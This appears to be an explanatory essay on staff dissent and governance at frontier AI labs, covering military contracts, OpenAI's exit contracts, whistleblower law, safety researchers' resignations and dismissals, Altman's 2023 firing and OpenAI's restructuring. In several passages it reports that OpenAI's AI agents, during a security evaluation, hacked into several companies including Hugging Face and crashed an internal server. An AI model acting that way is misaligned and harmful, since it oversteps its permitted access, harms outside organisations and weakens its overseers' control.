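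OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's limits, but it announced its own Pentagon deal on the day of Anthropic's deadline. It said the deal protected the same limits, which some legal analysts doubted. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned. Gizmodo's *There Was Just an Unusually Unsettling Pentagon-Related Resignation at OpenAI* reports her view that too little thought had gone into questions such as "lethal autonomy without human authorization". She also expressed deep respect for Altman and pride in the team's work, so her objection was to how OpenAI had made this decision.

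Altman conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, told Fortune that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee some protection against domestic surveillance, while Google's did not. However, OpenAI had published only part of its contract. Staff pressure probably contributed to OpenAI's decision to renegotiate, but customers were also boycotting ChatGPT.

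| Dispute | What staff wanted | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | Cancel the contract and never build technology for war | Let the contract lapse and ruled out AI for weapons, then dropped that pledge in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | End military contracts | Kept them |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Support Anthropic's limits, and deliberate before signing | Signed quickly, then agreed to renegotiate parts |
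| Google, 2026 | Refuse classified work, or accept it only with binding limits | Signed with limits it can't enforce |

Google's staff still argued in 2026, but in smaller groups and with less effect. The company had closed many of the places where thousands of employees could find each other, so Turner organised through private messages and approached one executive at a time. Layoffs had also made employees easier to replace. The largest difference may have been outside pressure. Google could leave Maven in 2018 without losing much, but in 2026 its competitors were signing and the government had just punished the one company that refused.

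Dean's case suggests that even a person Google badly wanted to keep might not be able to change such a decision, or might not be willing to try. Hirschman expected leaders to listen most to members who could credibly leave. Turner thinks the contract is as weak as one would expect if Dean never threatened to leave. Dean left with colleagues in August 2026 to start a company. He cited the fun and freedom of a start-up, and there is no public sign that the Pentagon deal was part of the reason.

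OpenAI is a partial exception to this loss of influence, since its leaders changed course after a public dispute. Anthropic's staff seem to argue freely, but there is no well-documented case of them forcing executives to give up something the executives wanted. That could mean staff have little power, or that leaders usually change their minds before an argument becomes public.

### Morale at Google DeepMind

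By the summer of 2026, many people at Google DeepMind were unhappy, and the military contract was only one of the causes. Half a dozen current and former employees spoke to Axios for *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale*. Some blamed the contract, which sources said came up often in exit interviews, and others blamed burnout from feeling one step behind competitors. Google's most powerful new model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months late.

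In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), one engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time. Engineers said Google had concentrated on defending its search engine and beating ChatGPT at conversation while rivals got ahead on coding. Several also found Hassabis distant. In August he moved from chief executive to chairman, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, who works in California, took over daily operations. Staff in London feared their lab was losing its independence.

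Google disputed much of this. It said that Hassabis was often in the London office, that DeepMind would keep its research autonomy, and that employees were not leaving in large numbers over the Pentagon. It told Axios that a smaller share of its AI staff had left in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and that more than 90% of people offered an AI job there accepted. These figures could be accurate even though Zeki found that DeepMind was hiring fewer people per departure than before. The unhappy employees were few and anonymous, but they agreed with each other about the exhaustion and being behind.

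In May 2026, some of the London staff stopped relying on persuasion and began the first formal attempt to unionise a frontier lab. The campaign traces back to Google's removal of the weapons pledge. A recognised union could require Google to negotiate over some matters, which staff can't do through letters or Slack channels. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, Britain's conciliation service. By August the two sides were still disputing which employees the union would represent.

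## What happens when employees take their objections outside?

OpenAI's staff could argue with their leaders while employed there, but until May 2024 many gave up the right to criticise the company when they left.

### OpenAI's exit contracts

On 17 May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a contract forbidding them to criticise the company. Revanur (2024), in *We Must Put an End to AI's Culture of Secrecy*, adds that the exit papers barred them from revealing that they had made this promise. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing all their vested equity.

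Employees normally keep vested equity whatever they say about a former employer. But company documents that Piper published the following week allowed OpenAI to cancel a former employee's vested equity or exclude them from the occasional share sales it organised. OpenAI was not publicly traded, so exclusion could make the shares almost worthless to their owner.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in April 2024, refused to sign the contract. He expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's net worth. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired that month, told Dwarkesh Patel that he had turned down equity worth close to $1 million rather than sign. Jacob Hilton, a researcher who had left a year earlier, said he signed only to avoid losing his equity. It's hard to know how many others signed for that reason, because the contract barred them from saying so.

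Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to cancel equity. He may have signed them without noticing the clause. OpenAI removed the terms from its exit papers and told former employees it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, except where the company had made the same promise in return. They still had to keep confidential information secret.

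The ban on criticism in these contracts mainly protected OpenAI's reputation, since confidentiality rules already barred former staff from sharing methods or model weights. Fear of the technology is therefore a poor explanation for the contracts.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI began releasing former staff from the contracts, thirteen people published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two had ties to Google DeepMind. Six stayed anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of deep learning, endorsed the letter, as did the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

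OpenAI told the New York Times it agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", and Google declined to comment. The signers had asked AI companies to accept four principles, and the labs' later conduct gives a better idea of their answers:

- **Contracts.** No company should forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding equity that people have earned. OpenAI had just conceded most of this. In July 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its own severance agreements had banned disparagement, and said it would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns.
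- **Anonymous reports.** Staff should be able to report risks anonymously to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with the right expertise. OpenAI pointed to its anonymous hotline, and Anthropic let staff report breaches of its safety policy anonymously to an executive. Neither channel led to an independent organisation.
- **Open criticism.** Staff should be free to discuss risks publicly if they protect trade secrets. OpenAI accepted this in general terms, though its economists later complained of pressure over what they published.
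- **Disclosure as a last resort.** If every other channel has failed, a company should not punish someone who makes confidential information about risks public. No major lab appears to have agreed to this.

The last request was the most demanding, because each employee would have to judge when the other channels had failed. A lab could reasonably worry that someone would publish the details of a dangerous capability to warn about it. But without this protection, an employee whose managers ignore a warning has to choose between keeping quiet and risking their job.

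### What the law protects

The signers pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws deal mainly with illegal activity, while "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated". So an employee who thinks a lab is training a dangerous model too quickly may have no illegal activity to report.

In October 2024, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that none of the other companies it graded had published a full whistleblowing policy. Governments have since added legal protections.

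| Rules | Whom they protect | What people can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's policy (2024) | Its staff | Breaches of the law or of company policy | Managers, an anonymous hotline or the authorities |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company who can act on it |
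| EU whistleblower directive (covering the AI Act since August 2026) | Workers, including contractors and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer or the authorities, and the public in limited circumstances |
| British employment law | Workers | Breaches of the law, or danger to anyone's health or safety | The employer or a regulator, and the press under strict conditions |

SB 53 partly closes the gap, because an employee can report a catastrophic danger even if the company has broken no law. But the act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It covers only certain kinds of incident, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. It wouldn't protect someone who reported a chatbot's effect on lonely users. It also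 protects only staff who work on catastrophic risks, so a salesperson or an ordinary engineer who came across such a danger wouldn't be covered.

The act also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so staff can report violations of the framework. But a lab that weakens its framework before acting is still in compliance, as long as it publishes and justifies the change. Staff can therefore hold a company to its current rules more easily than they can object when it loosens them. The drift that Vaughan described at NASA would show up in that loosening.

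British law covers a broader range of dangers, which matters for Google DeepMind's staff in London. The EU rules go furthest in protecting workers who tell the public, and can apply after the authorities have failed to act or when the danger to the public is imminent. But they cover only breaches of European law, and most frontier researchers work in California, where SB 53 doesn't protect someone who goes to a newspaper, posts on social media or confides in an outside evaluator.

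### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself.

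Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, summarises Coxon's argument as being that the labs' safety work is inadequate to the pressure it operates under. Coxon did not claim that the work was fake. Researchers can see the danger, but continue because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Coxon thought Anthropic understood the stakes well and had concluded that nobody else would act responsibly, so it had to build the technology itself. He argued that private companies should not make this decision alone, and that a solution might require a step as drastic as a temporary ban on making models more capable. He also wrote that executives expressed fear in private but chose their words to the press "to sound sensible".

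The whistleblower had been at Anthropic for only four months when he left, two months before his first shares would have vested, he told Mills (2026) in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. His sincerity is easier to believe because he would have profited from waiting until November. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which he criticised just as strongly.

Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors. He worried about what would happen later, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He thought people at the labs sometimes feared OpenAI or China too much, and that this helped them justify pushing ahead. His resignation is therefore evidence of what people inside the labs believed, but not of misconduct at Anthropic.

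Coxon said in a television interview that staff had too little time to think about the risks constantly (ABC News, *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace*, 2026). But he said the subject had come up more often in recent months, perhaps a couple of times a week, wherever someone worked in the company. If he was right, perceived stakes were rising among ordinary staff as well as founders and safety teams, though people who were already worried may notice such conversations more.

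### The replies to Coxon

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, putting the chance above 10% within a decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was "not clearly on track to". Hubinger and Coxon apparently agreed about the danger but disagreed about whether to keep working at Anthropic.

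paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, a post on a software developer's blog, collects other replies. Two more Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the moment called for extreme caution. Anthropic itself told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry.

Amodei argued in an essay published on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that AI companies should slow down so that safety work could catch up. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes his view that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

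The blogger argues that Amodei gave up nothing by agreeing. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban might be necessary, while Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. Amodei's plan would also let Anthropic choose its own pace, although Coxon had objected to private companies making such decisions. These differences are real, but Coxon viewed the essay more favorably than the blogger did. He told ABC News that it was "a substantial step" towards the slowdown he wanted.

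Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and had 169 million views by 13 September. Jan Leike's 2024 resignation post, which made a similar complaint about OpenAI, had reached about 6 million. The blogger thinks Coxon's posts spread further because colleagues still working at the labs confirmed what he had written. This probably helped, because readers could not dismiss him as one disgruntled employee. The Wall Street Journal also helped by publishing an exclusive 18 minutes before his first post. The public was already worried after OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, hacked into several companies that summer, including Hugging Face.

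It's hard to say how much Coxon changed. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development, but he was already drafting it. On the day Amodei's essay came out, Altman announced that OpenAI would give outside evaluators more access. The essay's publication was coordinated with other chief executives, so some of the preparation had probably begun before Coxon resigned. More than a thousand staff at leading AI companies had also signed a letter in July calling for a slower pace. Coxon's posts may have made it harder for executives to play down the danger, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI stopped training more capable models.

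### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

Less than a month after Coxon resigned, OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI had also asked two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the hack together, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. According to the letter the three later published, Wang had coined the term "pacing" for a deliberate slowdown.

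OpenAI said on 1 October that three researchers had mishandled sensitive information and broken company policies (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). On 9 October it said it had fired them after a thorough investigation, called their conduct a "significant breach of trust", and denied that it had fired them for raising concerns. It told NPR that they had broken its rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It did not make the details public.

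The Wall Street Journal was more specific, reporting from unnamed sources that the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Sinkewicz (2026) in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*. OpenAI did not name any such organisation in its statements, and METR declined to comment to NPR.

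Each researcher describes a different conversation with OpenAI. Korbak says the company told him, only verbally and without examples, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says the company told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang says OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting work, and that the IT department never removed it, though she had asked it to.

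On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Forlini (2026) reports that they denied leaking concerns about a new model to The Information, a technology news site. They asked OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor its models, keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, and protect open discussion. They also feared that the company would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR.

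Some of these accounts are compatible. OpenAI could have complained to Korbak about METR and also found other violations that he does not mention or does not know about. Wang agrees she had access to the inbox, so part of that dispute may be about whether she used it improperly. Balesni invited the company to put its concerns in writing, which would help the researchers answer them, though an employer may have legal reasons to say little about people it has fired.

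All three had also spoken publicly about AI risk in September. Balesni put the chance that AI could kill everyone at more than 10%, and Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" but very happy to be allowed to say so. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) found no reporting that linked such posts to the dismissals. Other OpenAI staff publicly called for a slowdown that month, and there is no sign that the company punished them.

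The dismissals could still discourage people from speaking, even if OpenAI had good reasons for them. Colleagues who don't know exactly what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe, so the cautious response is to avoid outside researchers altogether. SB 53 would help little, because it does not protect confidential conversations with an evaluator such as METR. OpenAI could have reduced this effect by telling staff clearly what people who work with evaluators are allowed to share.

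OpenAI's leaders said in an internal memo that they "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations, according to NPR. OpenAI also kept working with METR, announcing in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR would be one of its four embedded evaluators. But OpenAI stood by the dismissals, and the evaluators lost an inside contact who knew what to show them.

### Whether to leave or stay

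On 8 October, the day the researchers published their letter, Bengio published an appeal titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. In 2024 he had endorsed a letter meant to make it safer for lab employees to speak up.

There are good reasons to follow this advice. People who leave stop contributing to the race, and a well-known safety researcher's departure makes it harder for a lab to present itself as responsible. Former employees can speak more freely, at least now that the worst exit contracts are gone. They also no longer have unvested shares and admired colleagues as reasons to believe their employer is the careful one.

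The main argument for staying is that the lab will carry on without the employees who leave. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, argued in *Ten people on the inside* (2025) that even at a reckless company, about ten staff who care about safety could make a real difference. They could put in place safeguards that need few resources and that their managers would tolerate but never develop themselves. Even a well-informed outsider can't install monitoring software on a lab's computers. If these employees leave, the lab may replace them with people who worry less about safety, or not replace them at all.

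The effect of a departure therefore depends largely on the person's job. Coxon helped make models more capable, so his departure slowed that work, if only slightly. When someone like Korbak leaves, the lab may build its models just as quickly but understand them less well. Bengio's appeal is more persuasive for safety-minded people in Coxon's position than for those who run safeguards or help outside investigators.

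Where people go after they leave also matters. Amodei's group left OpenAI to found a lab that may well be more careful, but it also became a strong competitor to OpenAI. Bengio's advice avoids this problem if people leave the frontier companies altogether, as Coxon did. Those who join an evaluator, a university or a government may still influence the labs.

Hirschman's theory supports parts of both positions. He thought an organisation stops hearing objections when its most critical members leave, which is a reason to stay. But he also observed that officials who opposed the Vietnam War lost influence while they remained in government. Their colleagues came to treat them as official dissenters, listening politely and then ignoring them, because everyone knew what they would say and nobody expected them to resign. A lab that lets its staff predict human extinction in public could treat them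 the same way. Hubinger's candour informed the public, but there is no evidence so far that it changed a decision at Anthropic.

Hirschman recommended a public exit for people who can't escape the harm by leaving, and Coxon's resignation is close to what he had in mind. The theory fits his timing less well, because it predicts that such people will stay a long time, and Coxon left Anthropic after four months. But he had already moved there from OpenAI, and if he found the supposedly safer lab in the same race, he had few other labs to try. His case also suggests that people who leave and people who stay can support each other's objections. Coxon was free to make the accusation because he had left, and Hubinger's support was more credible because he still worked at Anthropic.

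An employee who has resigned can no longer threaten to resign, so staff may have more influence if many of them threaten to leave together unless the company changes course. Hirschman saw a boycott similarly, as a temporary exit that ends when the organisation improves. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board brought back Altman, and he returned within days. They wanted their chief executive back and had a valuable share sale to protect. The thousand people who signed the July 2026 letter showed that lab staff will also act together over safety, but signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a job.

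## What happened to the founding promises and the boards meant to enforce them?

OpenAI's staff defeated its board in November 2023, even though the board had full legal power to dismiss Sam Altman and its independent members owned no shares in the company. OpenAI's founders had wanted such a board because they expected AGI. The founders of DeepMind and Anthropic also asked for unusual controls, for much the same reason.

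### Why founders who expected AGI wanted special controls

In an ordinary company, directors answer to shareholders, who usually gain when the company grows quickly. People who expect AGI have reason to worry that such a company might release a dangerous system because it would be profitable, and that whoever controls the company might gain far too much power over everyone else.

When Altman testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026, he said the founders didn't think AGI could be "under the control of any one person" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). This account suited him, since he was answering Musk's claim that Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charity. But the founders did argue about control in 2017, when they discussed setting up a for-profit company to raise money and Musk wanted a majority of the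 shares. Altman testified that his co-founders asked Musk what would happen to this control if he died, and that Musk said it might pass to his children.

Brockman and Sutskever had doubts about Altman as well. The Mendocino Voice (2026), a local news site that covered the trial, describes a message they sent him during the same talks. They asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how it affected his political goals. Altman told the court he had been thinking of running for governor of California.

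In 2019, after Musk left, OpenAI set up a company controlled by the non-profit. Investors' profits were capped, and the non-profit would receive anything above the cap. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), written by critics of later changes to this structure, adds that OpenAI reserved AGI for the non-profit to govern and excluded AGI from Microsoft's rights to the company's technology.

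OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to put someone else's interests first. Humanity can't sue a company, so in practice the directors had to decide what the duty required, and they could only judge what they knew about. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, testified that she had thought the structure could resist pressure from investors. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she added that the structure depended on OpenAI's leaders keeping the board informed.

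### The board dismisses Altman

Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year before it happened (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). He had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and several directors then left in quick succession for unrelated reasons.

In the autumn of 2023 he took his concerns to the three independent directors: McCauley; Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy; and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora. They asked for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo. He used disappearing email because he feared a leak and thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions. On the first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against each other. He also sent a memo criticising Brockman.

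Most or all of the screenshots in the main memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. In one section, Sutskever accused Altman of misreporting a company lawyer's opinion about whether the GPT-4 Turbo model needed an internal safety review. He had not asked the lawyer, and under questioning he admitted that he didn't know whether the review had taken place. Asked why he hadn't spoken to other people named in the memo, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He thought the board had rushed the process because its members were inexperienced.

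The accusations may still have been true. Murati testified that Altman would tell different people opposite things, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports. McCauley spoke of repeated crises caused by Altman's behaviour. But the written case depended heavily on one executive, and the directors had not checked it well enough to defend it in public.

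On Friday 17 November the board announced that it had dismissed Altman because he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It gave no examples. It made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. Brockman resigned the same day.

Toner later testified that there was "no one single cause", but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. The directors did not say a particular model was dangerous, but McCauley did connect the decision to fire him to perceived stakes, since she worried about weak oversight at a time when the stakes "were going to get a lot higher". Part-time directors can't inspect a model themselves, so the more dangerous they expect models to become, the more they need a chief executive whose word they can trust.

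That weekend, the directors discussed merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever recalled that he was very unhappy about the idea and that the other directors were "a lot more supportive". The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Meanwhile, OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent.

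Her answer is defensible under the Charter, which counts the mission as fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps others bring about safe AGI. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that this was definitely not such a case. To people who had spent years building the company, her answer must have sounded as if a director was willing to throw their work away.

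On Sunday the board appointed another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, who had co-founded the video site Twitch. Microsoft then offered Altman and Brockman jobs running a new AI group. By Monday morning about 500 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and reinstated both men. Within a day more than 700 had signed, nearly the whole staff. Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return.

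### What the staff letter shows

Many of the people who signed the letter probably meant it as a vote of confidence in Altman, as it is often taken to be, but Sutskever signed it days after helping to dismiss him and had not changed his mind about the memo. He testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed, and ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) quotes his explanation that "the mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure".

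Almost everyone had the same financial reason to sign. Employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and those shares would have lost most of their value if the company had collapsed. Sutskever said he wasn't concerned about his own equity, which he estimated to be worth about $7 billion by 2026. Other employees' motives are harder to judge, because protecting their shares and protecting the mission both required keeping OpenAI together.

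Signing also carried little risk. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised a job to every OpenAI employee who wanted one. Once most employees had signed, holding out was more awkward than signing, particularly if Altman came back.

The signers' distrust of the board was at least partly the board's fault. They wrote that its members lacked "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees". Staff had seen a popular chief executive dismissed without an explanation, and McCauley testified that directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup". If the board had published its evidence on the first day, the response would have shown much better how loyal employees were to Altman once they knew the accusations against him. Sutskever had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way.

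The board's power therefore failed the first time anyone used it against the chief executive. Its members could legally remove him, but the staff could take their knowledge to Microsoft, which also supplied OpenAI's computing power. Altman said on a podcast that the board could legally fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this "its own kind of governance failure" (quoted in California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*).

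### The review and the trial

Altman testified that his dismissal left him angry and hurt, and that he agreed to go back only if the old board left and its replacement "would work with me". Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a software executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Rosie Campbell, who was still at OpenAI then, told the court she was concerned because the new directors lacked the same safety experience.

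The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to a short summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not out of concern about product safety or the company's finances, and his conduct did not require his removal. He rejoined the board. Altman gave much the same account at the trial, attributing the dismissal to miscommunication and lost trust and denying that he had lied.

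The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the investigation never produced a written report, according to Tech Brew, so outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale weighed Sutskever's accusations. The summary may be fair, but the board had taken office partly on the chief executive's terms and was deciding whether to keep him, so it needed stronger evidence than a summary to convince sceptics.

Musk's lawsuit put many of the participants under oath but did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk's lawyers, testified that a non-profit board should not tolerate a chief executive who withholds information or skips safety reviews. He assumed that Musk's lawyers could prove their version of the facts. On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late. It did not rule on the merits, according to Fortune's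 *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the non-profit's control of its company. Investors wanted ordinary shares without a cap on profits, and had made $6.6 billion of funding conditional on a change. But OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, not to object. They obtained 20 concessions before the restructuring went ahead on 28 October 2025. *Not For Private Gain* compares the old structure, the proposal and the outcome.

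| | 2019 to 2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Non-profit's control | Full control of the company | None | Safety and security decisions, and the appointment of directors |
| Non-profit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Non-profit's financial share | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Roughly 9% to 19% | 26%, with more if the share price rises enough |
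| Promise to assist a safer rival | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes, as part of the Charter |

The company is now a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. On safety and security, they must consider only the mission. That rule is stronger than what most companies have but much weaker than the one it replaced, because it doesn't cover matters such as lobbying or prices.

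The same people also hold nearly all the seats on the boards of OpenAI's company and its non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. As directors of the non-profit, they are supposed to supervise themselves as directors of the company. Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he could fire himself under this arrangement, and Altman eventually replied, "I have no present intent of doing so."

The financial terms create another conflict. The foundation receives extra shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, so it could lose money by insisting on caution. Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any year.

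Altman's defence is that the mission needed the money. "I do not believe I could get $200 billion into a nonprofit" through philanthropy, he testified. In December 2026 the New York Times valued the foundation at $167 billion, making it the largest charity in the United States, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). That is a very large sum for health and safety research, but it doesn't make up for the lost control if the founders were right that someone other than investors should decide what happens to AGI. The outcome resembles the goal displacement that Michels described.

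### The Safety and Security Committee

The non-profit's remaining control over safety depends largely on one small committee. OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 and made it an independent oversight body that September, as The Decoder reported. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, leads it and sits only on the foundation's board. According to Fortune (2025), the four-person panel can halt the release of any system it finds unsafe, whether because of weapons of mass destruction or harm to users' mental health.

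The committee has used its power. Kolter testified that it had formally asked for delays twice and had held up other models by requesting more information, and that nobody had pushed back. He didn't say which models, or why. A company can easily accept a short delay, so these cases don't show what would happen if the committee blocked an important product for months.

Not For Private Gain (2026) lists decisions that OpenAI's staff made before the Hugging Face hack of July 2026. On 27 June, people investigating suspicious activity by AI agents traced it to a security evaluation but advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations. The critics could not find out whether anyone had told the committee about these problems.

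The critics also found no sign that the committee had its own staff. Its members have other jobs, so they depend on the company to tell them what needs their attention, just as the old board depended on Altman. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the foundation as a "grantmaking organization". The critics took this as a sign that the foundation's leaders had lost sight of its duty to oversee the company.

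OpenAI said the committee was overseeing its review of the hack, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), and published a technical report in August. That oversight came after the hack, and the committee's best-known power, stopping a release, was little use because the agents did their damage during internal testing. But the agreement with the attorneys general also covers how OpenAI develops its models, so the committee could have asked about the evaluations earlier, and may have done so privately. Not For Private Gain opposed the restructuring and has reason to look for failures, but OpenAI could answer most of the group's questions by publishing what the committee knew and when.

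On 9 September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment research, to its board. He is its second director with no seat on the company's board, and the agreement required a second by late October. *OpenAI Report Card*, another critical assessment, calls this the bare minimum, since only two of the foundation's 11 directors are outside the company's board. Christiano's expertise may matter more than that ratio suggests, because a director who understands the research is harder to mislead.

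### The promise to help a safer rival

To avoid the late race it feared, OpenAI also promised in the Charter to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

The promise may have lost most of its force about a year later. The New Yorker obtained more than 200 pages of Dario Amodei's notes from his time at OpenAI. According to Tech Brew, they show that this promise was his top safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019, and that he discovered as the deal closed that Microsoft could veto any such merger. The notes give only Amodei's side, and he now runs OpenAI's strongest competitor. If the notes are accurate, though, OpenAI went on publishing a promise that it could not keep without permission from Microsoft, which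 had billions of dollars at stake.

The merger talks of November 2023 were the closest OpenAI is known to have come to joining a rival. The directors were looking for new leaders at the time, and Sutskever did not describe them as invoking the Charter. Although he believed deeply in the dangers of AGI, he "really did not want" a merger with a safety-minded competitor when one became possible.

In 2025 the attorneys general required the new company to adopt the Charter as the principles for carrying out its mission. OpenAI did not put the promise to assist a rival in its certificate of incorporation. According to Not For Private Gain, the promise would be legally binding on the company only if it were included there.

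In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five new principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Altman left out the promise to stop competing and wrote instead that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This statement is broader than the promise in one respect, because it could apply even when no rival is ahead. But it is a forecast that doesn't specify what would trigger such cooperation or oblige OpenAI to help anyone else finish first.

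OpenAI's website still had the Charter, including the old promise, in September 2026. In a policy document that June, OpenAI (2026) said the five new principles guided its work and didn't list the Charter's. Altman had written that the company would be transparent about "when, how, and why" its principles change, but he did not explain in his post why this promise was missing.

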